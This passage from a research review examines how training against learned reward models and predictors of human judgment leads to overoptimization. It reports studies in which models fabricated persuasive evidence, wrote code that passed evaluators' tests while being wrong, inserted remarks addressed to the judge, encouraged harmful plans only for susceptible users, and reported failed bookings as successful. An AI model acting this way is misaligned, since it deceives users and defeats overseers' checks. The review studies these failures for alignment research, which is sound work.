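People's accuracy in judging these solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This is only weak evidence that training for convincingness alone can't produce work that people find easier to check. The data come from the flawed pilot study with ten participants, and the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, which was among the sizes that benefited least. The solutions also came from the end of each round, when the prover had apparently already collapsed, and a developer would want to use a version from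 before that point.

The comparison is in one respect more favorable than real training against an expectation predictor would be, because the verifier learned from true labels, both at first and after every collapse. An expectation predictor learns only from people's judgments, including their mistaken ones.

### Beyond grade-school math

Rewards from a learned checker look more promising in later work on mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write olympiad proofs, which a program cannot grade by comparing final answers. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict these scores and list each proof's flaws. The proof-writing model was rewarded mostly according to the verifier's score, with about a quarter of the weight on how accurately it assessed its own proof.

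The researchers noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the flaws. They trained another model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws existed. Its ratings of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's proof scores.

They also kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard for it to judge. At first people labeled these proofs with AI assistance, but in the last two rounds the models produced all the labels through repeated checks. A proof received a low score if enough analyses reported a serious flaw and the meta-verification confirmed it, and it counted as correct if no analysis found a genuine flaw.

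The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results do not depend on the verifier's scores. They show that a policy can improve greatly when trained on a learned checker's scores, without the collapse seen in the convincingness-only experiment, at least when developers keep improving the checker.

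Repeated checking works best when the checks fail independently. If each analysis had a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it about once in 850 cases. But if none of them could recognize the flaw, running more would not help, and the automatic procedure would label the proof correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but the study did not use a prover that deliberately tried to deceive the verifier or test whether people found the proofs easier to check.

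*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the deliberate deception but applied it to single steps of reasoning. A "sneaky generator" turns a correct step in a solution into a wrong one. To test whether the change prevents a right answer, another model completes the solution several times from each version. The pair of steps qualifies only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. A critic then judges the altered step. If it finds the error, it gains a point and the generator loses one. If it misses the error, the reverse happens.

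After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues found that the critic learned more when its opponent was about equally strong. Because their generator improved more slowly than the critic, they matched the newer generator against the older critic. They used the trained critic to guide other models' problem solving, but did not train those models to write more clearly.

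Hammond and Adam-Day ran a test on computer code, which is closer to the coding assistant in the earlier examples. They took Python programs written by people and had a model insert small bugs, typically changing seven characters. They then trained GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds. Every version of the game made the verifier modestly more accurate than training it alone did, by around 11% at most. The versions that let the verifier question the prover worked best.

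Questioning also helps without any training, but not reliably. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 about its answers to 513 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The answers that passed were right 59% of the time, compared with 31% for the others. In engineering, which had only 25 questions, the answers that passed were right less often than the rest (31% compared with 56%). Even a strong verifier can thus be unreliable in some subjects, and users would need to know which ones.

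*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the game to classification, with a checker that sees only selected concepts from each example. One prover picks concepts that support the right category, and another picks misleading ones. The checker can decline to answer instead of making a confident mistake.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for correct results with a learned model that distinguishes human writing from AI writing, and trains that model alongside the policy. On a simple test of whether a policy exploits flaws in its reward, this almost eliminated the exploitation while keeping scores high. The learned model classifies outputs by whether they look human, not by whether people would expect them from an AI, but training against expectations would also need a separate reward for correctness and a learned model trained alongside the policy.

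### Where the right answers come from

Every version of the game that Kirchner and colleagues tested relied on known answers. The researchers needed these answers to label the verifier's training data and, in the versions with roles, to check whether a prover's solution matched its role. Known answers are easy to get for grade-school math, and its solutions follow familiar patterns. The researchers hoped that training on many subjects with known answers would also make a model's work easier to check in subjects without them, but they used only one dataset and did not test this. The method also needs tasks where people can justify their answers in words, and few people could write a convincing proof that a face is their friend's, even though most can recognize it.

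Replacing the known answers with human judgments would bring back the problem of systematic mistakes. If engineers always overlook the same kind of bug, the verifier will learn to accept it, and the helpful prover will earn full reward for writing it. The sneaky prover will not expose the problem, because it earns reward only for code that the engineers label as wrong.

When a prover fools a verifier, the verifier has made an error that retraining can correct. But when a policy produces work that would fool people, an expectation predictor that forecasts their approval is correct. Retraining it on the true results would make it a better judge of the work but a worse model of what people believe. Developers would probably need two models, one to predict what people expect and another, trained against attempts to fool it, to judge whether the work is right. None of these experiments combines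 the two.

The game also produces a model skilled at deception. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's solutions to train models that criticize other models' work. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training a powerful AI to mislead a weaker one could produce systems able to manipulate people. In the grade-school experiment, a single model played both the helpful and sneaky provers, so the same training taught it to write both clear solutions and convincing wrong ones. The prompt determined which kind it wrote.

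## How far a learned predictor can be optimized before it misleads

Developers who cannot keep retraining an expectation predictor on known answers need to know how far they can train a policy against a fixed one. They can't learn this from the predictor's test score. Vafa and colleagues' BERT predictor may have been accurate enough to compare eight language models, but nobody had trained those models against it.

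A predictor's errors matter more in training than in evaluation, because training reinforces whatever scores highest. Suppose a predictor scores 10,000 answers, of which only 50 deserve the top score. It gives the top score to those 50 and to 100 bad answers. It is right about 99% of the answers, which would be excellent for most evaluations. But two-thirds of its top-rated answers are bad, and a policy trained on its scores will learn to produce answers like those.

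### A large model in place of people

*Overoptimization* is training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with a worse true result. The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed to know the true quality of a policy's answers at every stage, but collecting that many human judgments would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of its choices to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers improved.

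They tried two kinds of optimization, *best-of-n sampling* and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Only reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If π(*y*) is the new policy's probability of giving answer *y* and π₀(*y*) is the starting model's, then

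KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the average is over the new policy's answers and the logarithm is natural. The result is zero if the two behave identically. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave once in 55 tries has a KL of log 55, or about 4. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Gao and colleagues found that the results were simplest to describe in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL. If *R* is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

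- *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*) for best-of-*n* sampling;
- *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *a* reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and *b* reflects how strongly overoptimization then worsens them. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

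Taking *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 as an illustration, best-of-*n* sampling gives these results:

| Number of answers, *n* | KL | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = 2. By *d* = 4, picking the answer the proxy scores highest out of 24 million is no better than taking the first answer the model writes. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

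With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a *d* of about 20 and return to zero at about 55. The real constants differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. So a KL that is safe for one method may be too high, or needlessly low, for another.

One of their examples of overoptimization uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy had ten answers to choose from, it picked "A sponge," which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it had 100 to choose from, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34, below the starting model's average.

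Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but this one shows that the gold model's scores can be wrong too. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the model that labeled its training data. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out another source of error, the difference between people's labels and what they really want.

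### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the proxy would not by itself produce these curves. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so long after extra length stopped helping. As the policy changes more, it produces more of these unfamiliar answers.

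Larger proxies could be optimized further before they misled. As the proxy grew, *b* fell smoothly, while *a* hardly changed for reinforcement learning. In the example above, halving *b* would move the best-of-*n* peak from *d* = 2 to *d* = 4 and double its height.

More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. On this evidence, a developer with a small set of human forecasts couldn't make up for it by training the predictor for longer or making it larger.

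The size of the policy mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger policies are no better at exploiting a predictor. They also did not expect either model to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

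### What later studies changed

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without fitting a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this method and two similar ones on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The quality of the summaries rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from the starting model. When the researchers allowed it to move far, it often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

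The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not matter much. Smaller policies overoptimized more than larger ones, which Gao and colleagues had not seen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization persists across reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization and methods that select among finished answers.

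The 2022 study had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have *M* comparisons and limit the KL to *K*, and a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a given question, then no policy can gain more than

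σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 100,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, the data term is 7.6, so the largest possible gain is 3.9σ. Allowing a KL above 7.6 adds no benefit and risks overoptimization. A million comparisons, ten times as many, would raise the data term to 9.9 and the possible gain by about 14%, to about 4.5σ.

More comparison data therefore allows more optimization, but the allowable amount grows very slowly. For large *n*, the KL of best-of-*n* sampling is close to log *n* − 1, so the formula implies that ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers.

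Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of *n* at which the gold reward peaked. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this value, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve based on log *M* accounted for 99.0%, so the results show that returns diminish steeply but are weaker evidence for the exact form of the curve.

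They did not test human labels or train a policy. The pattern persisted when they randomly reversed about a third of the labels, but this does not show whether it would persist with the systematic mistakes discussed earlier, which more data does not average out.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate predictor can produce a worse policy when used for training. They trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But when the judges were used to train policies, those that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of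 eight matched comparisons, according to the gold model.

That reversal is uncertain. The margin was clearly above zero in only five of the eight comparisons. The gold model also answered without reasoning and belonged to the same family as the judges, so it may have shared some of their preferences. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the policies trained with the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the results do not show that reasoning itself was the problem.

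A second result avoids some of these difficulties because it compares two versions of the same reasoning judge, saved at different stages of training. The later version was more accurate (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier one trained a better policy. This result comes from one series of runs and relies on the same gold model to rank the policies. Still, it shows that a developer who always picks the judge version with the highest test score may not get the best policy.

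In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) help to explain how this can happen. They trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, using the same data and changing only the random starting points. The models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them made the disagreements worse. The human judgments in the training data determined how the models scored familiar answers, but not how they scored the unfamiliar answers that training a policy produces.

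A policy can also score highly while losing something the scores don't measure, such as variety. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, the best policy trained by a quick judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. This made its openings easy to predict, but developers would not want that kind of predictability from a writing assistant.

### Judges of human behavior

Two projects from 2026 come closer to a model of human expectations, because they trained language models to behave as a person would. In both, the policy learned to exploit the judge.

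Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A language model judge compared each attempt with what the person had actually said, scoring whether it had the same meaning and included all the same information. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model got worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave to people's real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when it could reason before replying. Two people also compared the model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before it was trained against the judge, and never afterward.

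The trained policies wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of unnecessary affirmations. A long reply is more likely to include everything the person said, which is what the judge checked for.

Training the policy to make each real reply more probable, without a judge, worked much better and raised its win rate to 47.25%. Rewarding its reasoning only when that reasoning made the real reply more probable raised the rate to 49.75%, about the 50% expected if people could not tell the difference. The evaluation used only 100 samples, so the gap between these two methods could be chance, but both rates are too far above zero to be explained that way.

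In *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the policy took the opposite shortcut and learned to give short, generic replies such as "I'm fine." Some judges subtracted points for each mistake they found in a simulated person's reply, and such replies contain few claims that could be wrong. The researchers replaced the error count with a scoring guide and, for one group of tasks, added rewards for matching the length and wording of real replies. The replies then became much more realistic.

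In another task, which simulated social situations, the policy added remarks to the dialogue that were addressed to the judge, such as a statement that the relationship score should be perfect. The researchers added a second model to detect and penalize these remarks, which cut their rate from 20–25% to almost zero. A policy trained against a detector can also learn to evade it, so a low rate is more convincing if someone confirms it by reading the dialogues.

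These policies imitated people, but people may expect an AI to behave quite differently from a person. The judges in Gandhi and colleagues' study were also general-purpose models following instructions, not predictors fitted to a large set of human judgments. Still, both projects show that a reasonable description of human-like behavior can easily become a standard that no human-like reply would meet. Because an AI that says little rarely surprises anyone, an expectation predictor that penalized surprises could have the same flaw as the error-counting judges.

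The success of direct training suggests an alternative when people can write down what they expect. Developers could ask a sample of users to write the reply they expect from an assistant, then train the assistant on those replies. The assistant would have no judge to exploit, but it would still copy any false beliefs in the replies.

### Staying close to the starting model

The most common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL, so that the policy moves away from the starting model only when this raises the proxy reward by more than the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL. It acted much like stopping training early, though they warn that the result could depend heavily on their settings.

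A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tested five strengths, and the weakest produced the policy that the gold model rated highest. They did not test weaker penalties, so they may not have reached the point where weakening the penalty further would make the policy worse.

The penalty's reliability depends on how rare very large errors in the proxy are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when such errors are extremely rare (*light-tailed*), loosening the penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high true quality. When they are less rare (*heavy-tailed*), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

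A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a million tries, and the proxy overrates it. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL of only about 0.08. If the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million error adds about 4.8 points to the answer's reward, but only 0.05 to the average. If the error can add 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10 for the same KL, even though 99% of the policy's answers are no better than before.

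The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors. The researchers caution that heavy tails are common in real-world data, so the errors in rewards from other sources might have heavier tails.

### Ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, because the others may not overrate an answer that one does. The evidence is mixed, seemingly because the studies used labels from different sources. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used artificial labels and found that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without reducing performance. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

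In one test, a policy chose the best of several summaries. Its choices beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs. Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some faults, which every reward model in the ensemble scored favorably. Lists made up about 8% of the helpful answers in the human data but roughly half of the answers after training. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries. Rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which it might have gotten wrong.

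*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern mathematically. If the errors of *n* reward models cancel out on average, the loss from using the ensemble shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many models halve it. If the models share a bias, adding more of them moves the policy closer to what that bias favors most. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an example in grade-school math. The policy improved more smoothly with several models judging its solutions than with one, but in long training runs its accuracy still fell while its reward kept rising.

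An ensemble of expectation predictors would probably have this weakness, because all its members would learn from the same people.

### Fresh labels and stopping early

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers makes those answers less unfamiliar to it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If developers cover the same total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by *b* *d* log *k*. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in each round.

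In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

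The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from scratch each time. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Keeping the old labels takes more computing power, and restarting discards what the policy had learned, but both made the process more reliable. Retraining had similarly delayed the collapse of Kirchner and colleagues' convincingness-only prover.

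People's beliefs about an AI change as the AI changes, so fresh forecasts would update an expectation predictor on what people now expect, as well as covering the AI's new behavior.

Stopping early takes fewer resources, but developers have to know when to stop, and they can't learn that from the proxy's score. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below that of a policy trained by a judge with no special training. With the reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and a policy half that size peaked after about 320, so a stopping point that suits one model may be far too late for another.

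A small independent test could find the peak. With 400 new human comparisons at each checkpoint, far fewer than it takes to train a good reward model, developers could estimate the policy's win rate to within about 5 percentage points. The test only works if they keep these comparisons out of training.

### From preferences to expectations

The experiments all used models of what people prefer or how they talk, so applying these results to an expectation predictor is an inference. The inference is strongest for a predictor that scores the policy's own behavior. Gong and Zhang fitted their expectation score to people's choices between pairs of clips, using the same formula as most reward models. Training a policy on such a score can lead it to behavior that the predictor misjudges, so the policy would probably match people's real expectations better at first and worse later.

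The parallel is weaker for a predictor of success like the one Vafa and colleagues built. It works from the questions and does not read the answer it is forecasting, so the policy cannot word that answer to fool it. Its forecasts also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the enormous errors in the heavy-tailed case. Without the correctness bonus described earlier, the policy could still exploit the predictor's mistakes by failing wherever the predictor wrongly forecasts that people expect failure.

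The gold standard for an expectation predictor would also be different, because it would consist of forecasts by people who had no part in the predictor's training. A falling gold score would mean that the policy no longer did what people expected, even though the predictor's output indicated that it did. A rising score would mean only that the policy fitted their expectations better, and those expectations could be wrong.

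Nobody appears to have measured such a curve for a language model, although the experiment would be straightforward. Developers could pause training at regular intervals, ask new people to forecast what the policy will do on new tasks, and check how accurate the forecasts are. If accuracy fell while the predictor's score kept rising, the developers would know when to stop or retrain.

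## Whether training on human judgment produces errors people miss

A policy that overoptimizes its reward model often produces answers that no person would accept. For example, one small proxy reward model picked a description of a tornado as the answer to a riddle. Such errors do limited harm because anyone who reads them can reject them. Errors that both the reward model and people miss are more dangerous, and finding out whether training makes them more common requires human judges.

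### Judging answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran this experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two language models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people judge the models' work before and after training. Each model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

One model answered questions from QuALITY, a set of reading tests with passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. The problems have 34 tests each on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

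The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its problem's two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' ratings (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' ratings (0.63).

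Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on tests of their own. Nobody knew which version of a model had produced an answer, and correct judgments earned more pay. On 250 questions per task, the results were:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
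|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained version did not seem more convincing just because it failed on harder questions.

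In programming, approval and people's error rate rose by almost the same amount. If correctness did not change, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The same calculation gives a worse result for the first row. As a share of all answers, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right answers fell by about 5. After training, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

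Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few gullible people do not explain these results. The researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with everything. People did not try less hard, either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a *p*-value of 0.049 from only ten people.

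### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending answer A at the start and answer B at the end. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In a wrong answer about open-access journals, it made up figures for their economic benefits, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

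After training, the programming model wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found these hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed even though the model had never seen them. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake easily. The one written after training passed only 26.8%, and its evaluator accepted it because it passed every test they wrote. This is selective reliability within a single program, which works on the inputs people are likely to try and fails on most others.

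It is uncertain how far these results extend to better evaluators. The readers had three minutes for a 3,700-word passage, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. They misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before the model was trained. The answers counted as correct came from readers without a time limit, so careful people could have caught these errors. Wen and colleagues did not test judges with more time or expertise, but they point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each reply.

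In the reading experiment, the model may also have had little choice but to invent evidence. The researchers list the question and the answer options as its training input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had to argue about a text it could not see. The reward model trained on judged arguments had no passage in its listed input either, so it could not have checked a quotation. A model that could read the passage might have earned reward more easily by answering correctly.

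In the programming task, the model was given the whole problem, but its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human judgment. The result shows what happens when the reward is based on about as much checking as a hurried person would do. A learned predictor might check more or less than that.

### Training on correct results instead

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the cause.

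The comparison is more convincing for programming, where evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In the reading task, the perfect reward did not depend on the argument, and the model's arguments were generally unpersuasive. Many evaluators said they were unsure, which the study counted as not accepting the answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the model argued badly, so this task does not show that rewarding correctness makes a model's explanations honest.

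Someone who ranked the trained models by how often people approved of their work would have preferred those trained on the flawed rewards, although those trained on correct results were right more often. Relying on an expectation predictor that forecast approval accurately would have led to the same mistake.

### Misbehaving only with some users

The models in that study had no information about who would judge them. In ordinary use, a chatbot can learn a lot about the person who will press "thumbs up" or "thumbs down." Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train on such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

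They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. It also learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. Lang and colleagues describe the same incentive for the hidden installation error.

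In the first version of the experiment, every user's ratings rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement of harmful plans, while the rest rewarded good advice. The users' background descriptions contained hints about which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful replies and behave properly with everyone else.

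Out of 100 such users, a chatbot that always gives good advice pleases 98, and one that always encourages harmful plans pleases two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each the response it wants pleases all 100, so training favors it.

This pattern is easy to overlook. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain no misbehavior about 13% of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the pattern, because with 2% of such users the chatbot scored the same as before training.

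Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Adding examples from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, did little to change the therapy chatbot's behavior but made it look safer on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings but learned to talk people out of traveling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

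This experiment comes closer than any other here to producing a system that is dependable only for people who would object. It is also among the most artificial, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and language models supplied every rating. In one scenario, simulated users who took up a harmful habit reported enjoying it, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. It seems plausible that some would do so for flattery, and more plausible for a failed booking, because no user can see the error.

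If an expectation predictor made the same forecast for everyone, the policy could target only the mistakes that people have in common, not particular individuals. Developers might be tempted to make the predictor more accurate by giving it information about each user, since people expect different things. That would bring back the incentive to treat users differently according to what each fails to notice.

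### Error, selection and strategy

A model can produce a convincing wrong answer without the intention that the word "mislead" suggests. It may make a mistake that happens to look right. Training may also have made convincing mistakes more common because they earned reward, without the model representing anyone's beliefs. The model is using a strategy only if it represents what its judge believes and uses that to choose its answer.

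Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide a mathematical account of how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward does not target. They derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is in one round equals

cov(w, z) / average of w,

where *z* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, *w* is how strongly training reinforces the answer, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to go together.

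Suppose half of a model's arguments contain statistics, real or invented. Judges accept 60% of those and 40% of the rest, and each round of training reproduces arguments in proportion to how often judges accept them. Dividing the covariance, 0.05, by the average of *w*, 0.5, gives a 10-point rise in the share of arguments with statistics, from 50% to 60%. The share reaches 69% after the second round and 98% after the tenth. The model never needs to represent what makes statistics persuasive. Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on language models during training, and its estimates closely matched how common the traits became.

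Selection of this kind is enough to explain Wen and colleagues' results. Ordinary error alone can't explain them, because the same people judged wrong answers to the same questions and accepted many more after the model was trained. Part of the change may have been improvement, since the trained model's programs were less likely to contain common mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. But improvement doesn't explain why an evaluator would accept a program that passed fewer than half as many tests as the one it replaced.

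The behavior of Williams and colleagues' chatbot was more complicated because it depended on the user. But the chatbot could have learned to respond to cues in the user's description without working out what the user would believe. When the researchers let it reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while proposing to manipulate them. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent, because the chatbot had not used private reasoning during training and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

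Wen and colleagues also tested their own programming model with an adapted probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such a probe had detected the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993, but on their model it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal sign of deception, or the probe may have targeted the wrong one.

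It matters a great deal to developers whether a wrong answer comes from a habit that training has selected or from a strategy, though it makes no difference to someone who relies on the answer. A habit will keep producing the same sort of error, which better tests can catch, but a strategy can change when the tests change.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to detect a strategy is to change what a model believes about its judge and see whether its behavior changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with much stronger models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores it. A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long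 as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to make the rewards and intentions conflict.

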